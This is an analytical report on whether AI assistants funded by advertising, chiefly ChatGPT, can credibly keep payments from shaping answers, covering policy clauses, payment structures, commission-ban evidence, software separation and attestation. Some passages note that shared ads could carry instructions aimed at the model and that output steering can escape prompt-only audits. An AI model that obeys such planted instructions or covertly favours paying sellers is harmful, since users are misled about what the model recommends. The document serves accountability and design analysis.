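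The rule covers goals that a model adopts without instructions, so a company building on OpenAI's models can still give them commercial instructions. In another of the Spec's examples, a shop tells its assistant not to mention competitors and to steer customers towards the shop's products, and OpenAI treats obeying as correct. A booking website could therefore use a prompt like the one in the sponsored-flight experiment without breaching the rule on revenue.

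ChatGPT itself has stronger protection. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment never to use system messages in ChatGPT to "intentionally compromise objectivity", which seems to rule out a hidden instruction to favour sponsors. Users would probably learn of a breach only from an employee or a leak.

The Spec is also a target, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully meet it. If ChatGPT pushes one user towards an upgrade, the cause may be a flaw in training, and OpenAI could fairly deny that it had broken a commitment. The Spec covers only the model, not other parts of the product such as the ad system.

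In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. A tester should still use the exact text in force on the day of the test, because a revision can change single clauses while keeping the general approach.

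OpenAI already has a method for testing such clauses. OpenAI writes prompts for each part of the Spec and adds a rubric, a short note on what counts as compliance, to help a second model grade the replies. In one example, the rubric accepts only a single haiku. The method would work for any commercial fault that shows up in one reply, such as an unwanted upsell, but it can't detect a small rise in how often a brand appears.

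### One sentence rewritten as six clauses

A company could read the statement "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" narrowly. "Ads" may mean only the labelled boxes under an answer, which leaves out commissions, checkout fees and partnerships. "Do not influence" may mean only that advertisers can't edit an answer, or it may mean that the answer would have been the same if nobody had advertised. OpenAI says on its help page that advertisers have "no ability to shape, rank, or alter" responses, but OpenAI could favour its advertisers without giving them that ability.

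It is also unclear what counts as an answer. ChatGPT now shows product lists and can make purchases. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* describes Business Agents, which answer questions on behalf of companies. Users may not know whether a Business Agent's reply is an answer from ChatGPT.

A testable policy has to begin by defining its terms. In the example below, whose clauses and numbers are invented, "payment" means any money that OpenAI receives or expects from a company whose products ChatGPT might recommend. "Answer" means everything ChatGPT writes, lists or does for a user, except what it labels as paid for or as coming from another business.

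| Clause | What would show that it is false | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The systems that produce answers receive no information about who pays OpenAI, how much they pay or which ads a user will see, unless the user shares an ad. | A system message names an advertiser to favour | Staff, or auditors who can read the logs |
| 2. Payment does not change how often answers name a company's products, list them first or recommend them. A change of more than one percentage point is a breach. | Payment raises a brand's share of answers from 40% to 45% | Outside testers, ideally with an advertiser's help |
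| 3. OpenAI does not use ad clicks, purchases, advertising revenue or time spent to train the models that write answers, or to choose which version to release. | OpenAI releases the version that earned more from ads because it earned more | Staff, or auditors who can read training and release records |
| 4. Fees, partnerships and the use of OpenAI's payment tools do not affect which products or sellers appear, or in what order. | Two shops offer the same machine on the same terms, and the one that pays a fee consistently ranks higher | Merchants and outside testers |
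| 5. Apart from access to licensed text, no commercial agreement affects which sources ChatGPT uses, which tools it calls, what it asks users or what it remembers about them. | A company buys a suggested follow-up question | Staff, and companies offered such a deal |
| 6. OpenAI announces changes to these clauses 30 days in advance and publishes any confirmed breach within 30 days. | The wording changes without notice | Anyone who has kept a copy |

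The second clause comes closest to the original promise because it concerns the effect on users, however that effect came about. It needs a tolerance because answers vary by chance, and almost every test would show a breach if no difference were allowed. It also needs a fair comparison, because a brand that starts advertising on ChatGPT may be running a campaign elsewhere at the same time, and new reviews on the web could raise its share of answers without any breach.

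Tests of the second clause can miss influence that other clauses cover. Suppose OpenAI had trained a preference for its advertisers into a model that all its customers use. A tester who compared accounts with and without ads would find no difference, because the same model would write both sets of answers. The third clause prohibits this kind of training, but only people with access to the records could check whether the company had complied.

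OpenAI's current promises also constrain training the least. The company says that clicks on ads do not enter ChatGPT's memory, but its help page doesn't mention training on those clicks. If a provider tested two versions of a model and kept the one whose users clicked more ads, the chosen model's answers could make people readier to buy, even if it had no information about any advertiser. OpenAI's stated intention to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue counts against this but doesn't rule it out, because a company could regard a click as evidence of benefit. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that users can't audit whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted answers to favour a product unless they have access to its training data or fine-tuning (later training that adapts a model). Without that access, outsiders may still detect a large enough effect under the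 second clause.

The third clause includes time spent because longer conversations give a provider more chances to show ads. OpenAI wrote in January 2026 that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. In March it described this as a commitment not to optimise for "non-beneficial time-on-site". The March wording would allow OpenAI to train for longer conversations if it considered them beneficial, so the January wording is better for testing.

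Under the fourth clause, OpenAI could not have ranked merchants by whether they offered Instant Checkout, whatever its reason. That might occasionally be less convenient for users. The company could avoid this by letting users choose to see shops with a built-in checkout first, since the preference would then come from the user.

Content licences need separate wording because the provider pays the publisher for its articles. A clause about advertisers wouldn't cover this, since the publisher hasn't bought an ad, but the provider may still use the publisher's reviews more often, and those reviews may contain affiliate links. A ban on any effect from licences would go too far, because their purpose is to let the assistant use text it otherwise couldn't. The fifth clause therefore allows the assistant to use licensed text but not to favour it because it is licensed.

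The clauses would increase the chance of detection, p in the inequality G < p × L, more than they would increase the loss, L. In its ad policies, OpenAI lists penalties for advertisers that break the rules, up to account closure, but none for OpenAI if it breaks its own promise. Courts or regulators may sometimes hold a company to what it publishes. The sixth clause adds only publicity, so a provider that wanted to raise L itself would have to commit to paying if it broke the policy.

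### The case for broad principles

Providers have good reasons to prefer a short promise. The January sentence covers sponsored follow-up questions, biased framing and methods that no one has invented yet, while a list of six clauses gives a company reason to look for a practice that the list doesn't cover. Detailed rules also go out of date. OpenAI dropped the first version of Instant Checkout after six months, and a clause written for it would have been useless when ChatGPT Wallet arrived. Numerical limits have another drawback, because a provider that has done nothing wrong will sometimes exceed them by chance and have to explain itself in public.

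OpenAI makes a similar argument about its models' behaviour in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*. It compares its principles to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every situation and needs something like case law to interpret it. The October 2026 revision gives more weight to values so that models can use judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

But OpenAI also argues there for explicit rules. It says that if the only rule were to be "helpful and safe", people could not debate where the boundaries lie, and that published rules restrain a company because it has to change them openly. Both arguments apply equally to advertising. A policy can keep the broad sentence, add the six clauses as minimum requirements and state that the broad sentence still applies wherever the clauses leave a gap. The remaining drawback for the provider is that outsiders could then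 prove it wrong, which a credible commitment requires.

OpenAI already writes rules this precise for its advertisers. Its ad policies define an alcoholic drink as one with more than 0.5% alcohol by volume.

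## Choosing payments that do not reward steering

A provider can make its commerce policy more credible by choosing forms of payment that leave it little to gain from breaking the policy. This lowers G in the inequality G < p × L, so the promise can hold even if outsiders are unlikely to detect a breach. Payment terms are also easier to check than answers, because every seller that signs a contract knows what it pays.

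### What a worse recommendation earns

Suppose a user is choosing between two equivalent coffee grinders. One costs $100, and its seller pays the provider a 2% commission, or $2. The other costs $110, and its seller pays 12%, or $13.20. If the user buys the more expensive one on the assistant's recommendation, the user pays $10 more and the provider earns $11.20 more. The remaining $1.20 comes from the sellers, because the seller of the $110 grinder keeps $96.80 after commission, while the other seller would have kept $98.

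Steering can pay even if it drives most customers away. If 30 out of 100 users would buy the cheaper grinder, the provider would earn $60, but selling the more expensive one to only five users would earn it $66. Across a million such purchases a year, steering would add $11.2 million to G. The table uses invented rates to show how other forms of payment change this.

| Form of payment | Income if the user buys the $100 grinder | Income if the user buys the $110 grinder | Temptation that remains |
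|---|---|---|---|
| Commissions of 2% and 12% | $2.00 | $13.20 | Recommend whatever pays more |
| The same 5% commission from every seller | $5.00 | $5.50 | Recommend dearer products |
| The same $5 fee from every seller | $5.00 | $5.00 | Recommend buying something; leave out sellers that pay nothing |
| Commission passed on to the user | $0 | $0 | Find other income from sellers |
| Payment per view | 2.5 cents per ad | 2.5 cents per ad | Prolong conversations; keep large advertisers happy |
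| Subscription | No extra income | No extra income | Spend less on answers; push upgrades |

An equal flat fee removes the provider's reason to prefer one paying seller to another, but the provider still earns nothing if the user repairs an old grinder or buys from a shop that pays no fee. Walmart, which earns money when its shoppers buy more, has an AI assistant called Sparky. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) reports that Walmart's chief executive told investors that shoppers who used Sparky spent roughly 35% more than those who didn't. People planning a big purchase may be more likely to use an assistant, so the figure doesn't show that Sparky caused the extra spending.

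If the provider passes the whole commission on to the user, the grinder with the lower list price costs the user $98 and the more expensive one costs $96.80. The second is then the better buy, and an honest assistant should recommend it. A provider that keeps a fifth of each commission still gains $2.24 from steering, so a partial rebate reduces the incentive to steer but doesn't remove it. Rebates could also lead to higher prices. Edelman and Wright's *Price Coherence* studies markets where a product costs the same whether people buy it directly or through an intermediary. Buyers then choose the intermediary with the best benefits and ignore the fees it charges sellers. If assistants competed in this way, sellers could raise prices to recover the fees, and people who don't use an assistant would pay those higher prices too.

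In September 2009, a German online bank let clients pay a flat fee of 0.7% to 1% of their portfolio a year. In return, it dropped its sales charges on investment funds and refunded the payments it received from fund companies. *Switching from commissions on mutual funds to flat-fees* (Meyer, Uhr and colleagues, 2023) compared 699 clients who switched with similar clients who stayed on commission. The switchers became at least 38% more likely to follow a recommendation, although the advisers were on salaries and recommended similar products under both schemes. In a small survey, flat-fee clients also rated the advice as fairer. The clients had chosen to switch, and the researchers say their results do not make a case for banning commissions. But the results suggest that a provider could gain trust by changing how it is paid, even if its advice was already sound.

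Payment per view doesn't depend on which grinder the user buys, but it rewards longer conversations, and a large advertiser may spend less if the assistant keeps recommending its rivals. Payment per click adds a reason to leave a question partly unanswered, so that the user clicks an ad to find the rest. OpenAI therefore increased the temptation to steer users when it added payment per click in 2026.

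Subscriptions give a provider no stake in any particular purchase, but they can affect the quality of its cheaper plans. In Ji and colleagues' model, the provider makes its middle plans, which carry some ads, worse than it would if it sold only subscriptions. Premium users then have less reason to switch to a cheaper plan, so the provider can charge them more for the same ad-free service. The model assumes a single provider, and competition would limit this effect. Even so, combining subscriptions with payment per view gives the provider much less reason to favour the $110 grinder than any commission it keeps that varies between products.

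### When sellers compete through commissions

Some economists argue that commissions can improve advice. In the model by Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, two firms sell different products through one adviser. Each product suits some customers better, and only the adviser has information about which. The firms choose their commissions first and their prices second. The adviser then recommends product A if the probability that it suits the customer is at least

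q* = 1/2 − (f_A − f_B) / (2w)

Here f_A and f_B are the commissions in dollars, and w is what an unsuitable sale costs the adviser through fines, lost business or a bad conscience. Suppose A pays $2, B pays $13.20 and w is $50. The adviser then recommends A only if it is at least 61% sure that A is the better match. If w falls to $20, the threshold rises to 78%. If w is $11.20 or less, the adviser always recommends B.

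If both firms have the same costs, they end up paying equal commissions. The difference in the equation is then zero and the advice is unbiased, however large the commissions are. If one firm can make its product more cheaply, it has a larger profit margin and offers the adviser a higher commission. Some bias towards that firm is efficient, because customers for whom the two products are almost equally suitable should get the one that costs less to make. For example, if A costs $20 less to make and a good match is worth $100 more than a bad one, the best threshold for A is 40%. Banning commissions, or setting a low cap that both firms reach, would return the threshold to 50%.

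Disclosure has mixed effects in the model. Customers who see a high commission trust the recommendation less and will pay less for the product, so both firms cut their commissions. The cheaper producer cuts more and loses sales. This shift in sales improves the allocation when w is low and the hidden commissions had tilted advice too far, but worsens it when the adviser cares a lot about suitability. Disclosure also weakens the adviser's incentive to become better informed, because the adviser receives less of the value of good advice as commission.

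For an AI assistant, w corresponds roughly to p × L for a single recommendation. If users can't detect steering, w is small, and disclosure is then preferable under the model. But this depends on customers correctly working out from the commissions how biased the advice is, an assumption that Inderst and Ottaviani call crucial. In the e-book experiment described earlier, "Sponsored" labels and a warning had little effect on what people chose.

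The case against bans is also weaker for a shopping assistant than for the adviser in the model. An assistant can see that one grinder costs $10 less, so it doesn't need a commission to direct users to it. And in the model, firms set prices equal to what customers expect the recommended product to be worth. Customers therefore gain nothing on average under any of these policies, and only the firms and the adviser benefit from a more efficient outcome.

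### What happened when governments banned commissions

Britain's Retail Distribution Review stopped investment companies from paying commission to financial advisers at the end of 2012, so clients had to pay advisers directly. The ban reached online investment platforms, which sell funds from many companies, in April 2014. The *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014), an early assessment commissioned by the British regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, found that sales of products that had paid high commissions fell and sales of those that had paid little or none rose. Other trends couldn't fully explain why the shift came just as the rules took effect. Product prices fell by at least the amount of the old commissions, but some clients paid more for advice.

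The platforms are the closest parallel to AI assistants, because they publish recommendations online and offer no personal service. *Best buys and own brands* (Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2019) uses confidential FCA data on three large platforms from 2006 to 2015. Before the ban, fund companies typically gave platforms 0.5% to 0.75% of the money invested, and investors couldn't see these deals. The paper estimates that a fund had a 4.2% long-run chance of being on a recommended list, rising to 6.4% if it paid the platform an extra 0.42% of the money invested. Analysts at Morningstar, a research firm with no such payments at stake, did not favour the funds that paid more.

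After the ban, investors' costs fell by 0.26 percentage points a year on funds available both before and after it, and by 0.33 points when the researchers included funds that the platforms had dropped or added. That is a saving of £26 to £33 a year on £10,000. The platforms' recommendations also began to contain useful information beyond Morningstar's ratings.

But the platforms favoured their own funds more after the ban than before it. Over the whole period, an estimated 14.6% of own-brand funds were on the recommended lists in the long run, compared with 3.9% of otherwise identical funds from other companies. Investors partly allowed for this bias because they could see the brand name, but they had not allowed for hidden commissions. An AI provider that gave up commissions might likewise start to favour its own shopping or payment services.

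Total costs fell less than product costs. Beard (2018), in *Fund Fees Drop 20% But Investors Still Flock to Passives*, reported a 20% fall in fund fees. Fedorova, in *Retail investment fees in UK remain above 2.5% a year*, cites an estimate by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton that people who bought both advice and products paid 2.56% a year, down from 2.86% just before the ban. That saved them £30 a year on £10,000, and higher charges for advice probably explain why they didn't save more.

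The Netherlands banned commissions on complex products such as mortgages and life insurance in 2013. Australia's Future of Financial Advice reforms banned most commissions on new investment advice the same year, but many existing commissions continued until 2021, which makes it harder to compare outcomes before and after the ban. The effects of both reforms on product choice and cost are less clear than in Britain. The economics consultancy Oxera (2015) compared several countries and thought it was too early to fully assess most of their restrictions. The Dutch regulator planned to wait until 2017 to do its own review.

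Israel offers cleaner evidence, though it limited commissions rather than banning them. In 2013 its government cut commissions by different amounts for different types of fund, so a researcher could compare the types. *Regulating Commission-Based Financial Advice* (2022) found that fund fees fell substantially and that investors put more money into the funds. Funds with price-sensitive investors received 35% larger inflows.

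### Whether poorer clients lost access to advice

Critics of the British ban argued that people with small savings would lose access to advice. Advice had seemed free under the old system, and a client with £5,000 to invest may not want to pay several hundred pounds for an hour with an adviser. Some evidence supports this argument. The FCA's 2014 review reported that banks had withdrawn from advice and that some firms were concentrating on wealthier clients, although the banks also had other reasons. Ring (2016) concluded in *The retail distribution review* that the reform had reduced commission bias but left people's needs unmet. By 2020 the average advised client had more than £150,000 under advice, according to the FCA's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020). About 8.4 million people with at least £10,000 to invest had received no formal support with investment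 decisions in the past year.

The 2014 review, however, found that most advisers were willing and able to take more clients, and that clients dropped by one firm had probably found another. Some people had stopped using advice because they could now see its price and didn't think it was worth paying. In 2020 the FCA reported that 4.1 million adults had taken financial advice in the past year, up from 3.1 million in 2017. The most common reason people gave for not seeking full advice was that they didn't think they needed it.

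These figures don't establish how the ban affected access to advice. The increase since 2017 is measured from a year when the ban was already in force, and the 2020 figures don't show how many people without support would have received advice under the old system, or whether that advice would have been any good. Some people with modest savings probably lost their adviser because of the ban, but the evidence doesn't show that access collapsed.

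Many British advisers softened the change by charging clients only if they went ahead with an investment. This made advice affordable to more people, but it still gave advisers a reason to recommend investing, much as a flat fee per sale gives an assistant a reason to recommend buying.

The objection applies less to an AI assistant, because producing an answer costs far less than an hour of a person's time. The objection would be strongest if a provider gave up all income from advertisers and sellers and charged every user instead. But a provider that replaced commissions with payment per view could keep a free plan without earning more from one recommendation than another.

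### LendEDU and the guidance on comparison tools

LendEDU, an American website that compared student loans and other financial products, illustrates the risk of letting a company that ranks products also negotiate its payment. The site told users that its ratings were "completely objective and not influenced by compensation in any way". In February 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that LendEDU had sold its rankings to the highest bidder.

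Delaware Business Now's *Feds sue Delaware-founded LendEDU over rating, endorsement practices* (2020) describes emails cited in the complaint. After a lender fell from first place to third in LendEDU's rankings, LendEDU's chief executive offered to restore it to the top for $9.50 a click. A colleague later asked for $16.50 because the company needed "to justify the move from a business perspective". They settled on $15, and the lender kept first place. The higher price raised LendEDU's income without making the loan any better for borrowers.

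LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 and to stop making such claims, and the FTC later made the order final. At $15 a click, the lender would have paid that much for about 23,000 clicks, so the penalty may have been small compared with the income from selling rankings. Breaking the order could be much more expensive, at up to $43,280 per violation. Per-click payments also influenced rankings at Trivago, a hotel comparison site that an Australian court found had misled users.

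The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) addressed such arrangements more generally in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-01* (2024). American law prohibits companies from taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer who reasonably relies on them to act in the consumer's interests. The CFPB explained that comparison websites, apps and chatbots could break this law by steering people to financial products that paid the operator more. Regulators did not have to prove that consumers had suffered substantial injury. The CFPB was less concerned about operators that took payments but ignored them when deciding where to place products, and the circular did not cover advertising clearly separate from the recommendations.

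The circular applied only to financial products, so it would not have covered the coffee grinders. But assistants now deal with personal finance as well. Owens and Law note that in May 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with Plaid, a financial technology company, to offer personalised financial guidance.

Equal fees can still reward steering, as one of the CFPB's examples shows. A lender pays for applications only if a website sends at least 1,000 within 14 days, and on day 13 the site starts directing more people to that lender. Suppose the fee is $20 an application and the site has sent 990. The last ten applications are worth $20,000 to the site, because without them it receives nothing. A provider that charges every seller the same fee should therefore also rule out volume targets and bonuses.

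The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. It explained in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that it wanted to reduce compliance burdens and its own enforcement, and that companies had no strong claim to rely on non-binding guidance. It gave these reasons for all 67 documents and did not argue that its analysis of steering was wrong. It also said that the withdrawal was not necessarily final and that state attorneys general could still sue under the same federal law. Steering of this kind may therefore still be illegal in the United States, but a provider that does it has less reason to expect a federal case, which lowers p × L.

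## Keeping advertising data out of answer generation

Even if its payment terms give it little reason to steer users, a provider that sells advertising holds data that could change its answers, such as who advertises, how much each advertiser bids and which ads people click. It can build its software so that none of this data reaches the parts that write answers. This firewall also guards against influence that nobody at the company intended.

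### Noninterference

In 1982 the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference, a security property for shared computers. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes the output the second receives. In principle, a tester can check this by deleting the first group's commands from the full record and running the rest again. If the second group's output is exactly the same, no information has passed to it from the first.

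For an assistant, the first group is the advertisers and the ad system, and the second is the users who read the answers. Because answers vary by chance, the test has to compare probabilities:

P(y | x, a) = P(y | x, a′)   for every y, x, a and a′

Here y is an answer, and x is everything that comes from the user, including the question, the conversation so far and the user's settings. Both a and a′ stand for states of the advertising data, and they can be any two states, such as today's list of advertisers and bids and an empty list. For the same user input, changing the advertising data must not change the probability of any possible answer. The condition fails if advertising changes a brand's share of answers at all.

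This is stricter than Qiu and Mei's measure of influence, which follows one product at a time, because the equation also covers the wording, the choice of sources and the questions an assistant asks. It restricts only how advertising data affects answers, so ads may still depend on the conversation. OpenAI, for example, lets its ad system use the current chat, including the model's replies, when a user has personalisation on. That matters for privacy but doesn't violate noninterference.

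A fair test must keep the user's plan the same, because free users who turn off ads also lose some tools, which can change the answers they get.

### Where advertising data could reach an answer

An assistant has many parts, and each needs its own rule. The table applies noninterference to the main ones.

| Part | What it may use | What must not cross the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | Page text, licensed articles | Whether a site's owner advertises |
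| Product ranking | Price, stock, reviews | Bids, ad budgets, sales reports that only advertisers send |
| System prompt | The date, the user's settings, general rules | Advertisers' names, the ad about to appear, revenue goals |
| Model | The conversation and search results | Any adjustment that depends on who pays |
| Memory | What the user has said | Ad clicks, notes saved to help choose ads |
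| Ad selection | The conversation and the answer | Its choice of ad, or any score behind it, back into the answer |
| Later turns | An ad that the user chose to share | All other ads |

OpenAI says it has built the basic separation between advertising and answers. EconoTimes reports that the services, models and code that choose ads are separate from those that generate answers, so an outage on the advertising side doesn't delay the answer. This shows that answers can be generated without advertising data, but not that they make no use of it when the ad service is running.

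Data are harder to separate than software. Shopify's catalogue supplies product information to ChatGPT, and in September 2026 Shopify also became OpenAI's first e-commerce partner for advertising. The ranking system can safely receive a product's price from the catalogue, but not information about whether the shop advertises.

Advertisers can now send OpenAI information about purchases, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data*. This data would help a ranking system predict what people buy, but shops that don't advertise have little reason to send any. A system trained on it would therefore have better evidence about advertisers' products and might favour them without being told to.

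Advertising could also influence answers through search queries. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, reports that OpenAI's system writes its own queries to find matching ads and that advertisers can't see them. If a provider used the same component to write the web searches behind an answer, tuning it to find better ads could change which pages the model reads.

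In *Technical breakdown of OpenAI's ChatGPT advertising platform and attribution system*, Buchodi analysed traffic from consenting users' phones and found that ads arrive in the same data stream as the answer. An ad can join that stream without passing through the model. The stored conversation matters more, because a model processes the earlier messages again before each reply. If a provider stored the ad as part of the assistant's message, the model would receive it on the next turn.

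A provider also cannot rely on choosing the ad after the answer is complete. OpenAI is testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image and disappear once it is finished. A slower image would keep the ad on screen longer, so a thorough test of whether advertising affects answers would treat the waiting time as part of the answer.

An ad system's permission to read a user's memories should be separate from its permission to save new ones. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT "may save and use memories" when selecting an ad, if the user allows it. Reading a memory to choose an ad does not change the assistant's answers. But if the ad system could save a note that the user is fitting a new kitchen, to help it choose ads, later answers would draw on that note too.

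When a user selects "Ask ChatGPT" on an ad, the ad becomes part of the model's input. Security researchers call a deliberate exception like this, to a rule that otherwise keeps advertising data out, declassification. The advertiser wrote the text that the model is responding to, so OpenAI's claim that advertisers don't influence ChatGPT's responses about shared ads is too strong. An advertiser could also include instructions aimed at the model. A provider can limit the damage by marking the ad as untrusted text and removing it when the conversation ends. Sponsored Agents need the same rule, since a user may return to ChatGPT after a long exchange with a company's agent.

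The boundary around the model has to include the software that runs it. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, lists the places where a company could shift a finished model's answers, including hidden instructions, retrieved pages, the model's internal signals and the odds of each next word. A change to the odds has the form

P′(w) ∝ P(w) × exp(λ × s(w))

P(w) is the model's own probability that the next word is w, s(w) is a score someone has given that word, and λ sets the strength of the change. The ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a model is about to name an espresso machine and has a 40% chance of choosing a certain brand. If λ × s is about 0.2 for that brand and zero for the others, its chance rises to 45%. This change doesn't appear in the system prompt, so an auditor who checked only the prompts would miss it.

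Camargo also proves that someone who sees only the answers can't tell whether a bias comes from such a change or from the model's training, because either can produce exactly the same probabilities. The proof concerns what is possible, and Camargo doesn't claim that any large provider secretly steers answers this way.

### How ads can shape a model that never receives one

A provider can satisfy every rule in the table today and still use a model that last year's advertising helped to shape. Let θ stand for the model's weights, the numbers that it learned in training. The condition

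P(y | x, θ, a) = P(y | x, θ, a′)

can hold perfectly for today's advertising data even though θ would be different if the company had never sold ads.

OpenAI already collects the data this would require. It counts how often people view and tap ads and uses the counts to judge how well the advertising works, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. It expanded its measurement tools and partnerships in October 2026 (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026).

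Advertising data could enter training directly. If a provider rewarded a model for answers that led to a click or a purchase, the model would learn to write answers that make people readier to buy. Lin and colleagues, whose own advertising system appears later in this section, describe a 2025 method by Zhao and colleagues that trains a model to balance ad revenue against user experience. Lin and colleagues object that Zhao's model must be retrained whenever the list of advertisers changes. A model trained to encourage purchases in general wouldn't need this retraining, because that tendency would suit almost any advertiser.

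Using ad revenue to choose which model to release can have the same effect, even with no advertising data in training. The third clause of the example policy forbids this. In a hypothetical example, a provider compares two new versions of its model each month. By chance, one recommends a purchase two percentage points more often than the other, and it earns more from ads. If the provider always releases the higher earner, the rate of purchase recommendations rises by one point a month compared with choosing at random. A model that recommended a purchase in 30% of its answers about fitness would do so in 42% after a year.

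Targets for keeping users could have a similar effect. People may return more often to an assistant that flatters them or ends every reply with another suggestion. Advertisers' preferences about content could matter too. OpenAI says it is developing ways to assess brand suitability, meaning whether a company would want its ad to appear beside certain content. If answers that criticised products attracted fewer ads, a company comparing models by revenue would favour a less critical one.

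None of this shows that OpenAI trains or chooses its models by their advertising results. In March 2026 OpenAI cited users' low rate of dismissing ads as a reason to expand its advertising, but that was a decision about the ad business. Axios reported that Assad Awan, an OpenAI executive, told reporters in May that ads "do not influence the core organic model". Taken literally, this would also rule out influence through training, but OpenAI could abandon a remark to reporters more easily than a published policy.

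A company that depends on advertising could not meet a rule that advertising must never have affected its model. Ad income pays for computing, and without it the company might have trained a smaller model. A workable rule would let ad income affect how much the company spends on the model, but not which answers it trains the model to prefer.

### Controls, from separate services to attested hardware

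OpenAI says it already uses separate services and permissions for ads and answers. This makes it harder for an engineer to connect ad data to answers by accident, and anyone doing so on purpose has to change the permissions. The provider has to maintain two systems and pay for extra models to process the same conversation. The separation fails if both systems share a catalogue or testing tool, or if the same employee can change both.

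For advertising, the other controls are proposals, and OpenAI's help page on ads mentions none of them. A provider could log every transfer of data between its services so that an auditor could search for any transfer from advertising to answers. But a "merchant quality" score calculated partly from advertising spending would look harmless in the log, so the provider would also have to record each dataset's inputs back to their original sources. These records would be expensive to keep and would contain sensitive information, and they still wouldn't show whether an employee had copied figures by hand.

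Excluding ad data from training addresses the slow route, but it also discards some useful evidence. If a customer buys a machine and doesn't return it, the recommendation may have been a good one. The exclusion is also incomplete, because a user who has just seen an ad may ask about the brand in the next message. If the provider trains on conversations, that message can enter the training data even after the provider has deleted every record of the ad. Training only on conversations from ad-free plans would avoid this, but the model would learn less about what people on free plans need. The provider would also have to hide advertising revenue from the people who compare new versions of the model, and whether it can do so depends on how it sets their targets.

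Replaying requests with the ads switched off comes closest to the original test for noninterference. The provider saves a sample of requests, runs each again with an empty advertising database and compares the two answers. Replaying one request in 10,000 would add about 0.01% to the computing required.

Both runs of a replay should ideally give identical answers if they start from the same random numbers, but servers can produce slightly different results depending on what else they are processing, so the provider needs to compare the answers statistically. Web pages also change between runs. The provider can avoid this by reusing saved search results, but then the replay can't detect an advertiser's influence on the search itself. A replay also can't detect any effect that advertising had on the model during training.

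Outsiders have to trust the provider to run the replay honestly and on the software that users actually get. Signed builds and hardware attestation could reduce the trust they need. A signed build is a program with a cryptographic signature that links it to the source code it came from. In attestation, a secure part of the server's hardware takes a fingerprint of the software it is running and signs it. Camargo proposes an attestation of this form:

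R = Sign_K(H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t)

H produces a short fingerprint that changes if its input changes. The fingerprints cover the model's weights θ, any rules I that adjust its answers, the settings S for choosing words, and the code C. The time is t, and K is the key that signs the whole record. An auditor who had tested one version could then check that users were getting that version. The formula leaves out the system prompt and the retrieved pages, but a longer list later in the paper includes both.

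Since 2024, Apple has used attestation of AI servers to protect the privacy of requests to its AI features. A user's device sends these requests only to servers whose software Apple has made available for inspection. Attestation would be harder for the provider of an advertising-funded assistant, because the assistant's prompts, ranking rules and search index change constantly, and each change would produce a new fingerprint to review.

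Attestation can show that the declared software ran, but Camargo stresses that it can't show that the declared rules are fair. An attested program could still request the "merchant quality" score from an unattested server. A model's fingerprint identifies its weights but not why the provider chose them, so an auditor would also need the training and release records.

### Designs that put advertising inside the answer

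Some researchers reject the separation and make advertising part of how the model writes its answers. OpenAI considered something similar before launching its ads. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI discusses an ad-driven strategy centered on ChatGPT scale and media partnerships* relays a report that early discussions included ads "within or alongside" responses.

In 2024, Dütting and colleagues proposed a token auction, in which advertisers bid for influence over each token (a word or part of a word). Each advertiser supplies a language model that reflects the text it prefers, and the auction combines the models' probabilities according to the bids. In a simple version, a $2 bid has twice the weight of a $1 bid. Dütting and colleagues intended the method for writing advertisements, but an assistant could use it to write ordinary answers.

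*AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is meant for ordinary answers. It finds ads that match the user's question, then raises the probability of the words that complete a sponsor's name, but only after the model has begun the name by itself. A small trained component decides how much to raise the probability and when to stop. Training rewards the component for mentioning the sponsor and for choosing words the model already considered likely, and penalises it for distorting the model's probabilities.

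Neuron auctions let advertisers pay to change a model's internal activity while it writes. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (Yun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that identifies the internal units most closely associated with each brand and amplifies them. Advertisers choose from a menu of prices, and those who pay more get more units amplified. The platform sets its prices to maximise advertisers' payments plus a weighted estimate of the answer's quality. For instance, if the platform values one point of quality at 2 cents, it gains from an intervention that lowers quality by one point if the intervention brings in 3 cents, but not if it brings in 1 cent.

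These designers argue that ads need not make answers worse for users. Advertising can pay for free access, and a relevant product that fits naturally into the text may disturb a reader less than a box advertising something unrelated. On a benchmark for advertising in model responses, AdSteer scored 14.1% higher on average than the strongest rival methods. Yun and colleagues report that their method keeps the text natural and argue that ads inserted afterwards disrupt it.

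The evidence supports only part of this case. That comparison tested AdSteer against other ways of adding ads, so it doesn't show that AdSteer's answers are as good as answers without ads. Yun and colleagues used a language model to estimate whether answers remained helpful, coherent and responsive, but an answer can score well on all of these while recommending a machine that suits the user slightly less than another would. All three methods also violate noninterference by design when a provider applies them to answers, because the advertiser pays to change the answer.

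*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first writes an answer without ads, then inserts fixed, labelled ads between its passages. The answer's sentences and their order don't change, so removing the ads restores the original. Xu, Chen and colleagues object that a model writing ads on the spot can invent unchecked claims. If the ads are fixed, the provider can screen them in advance.

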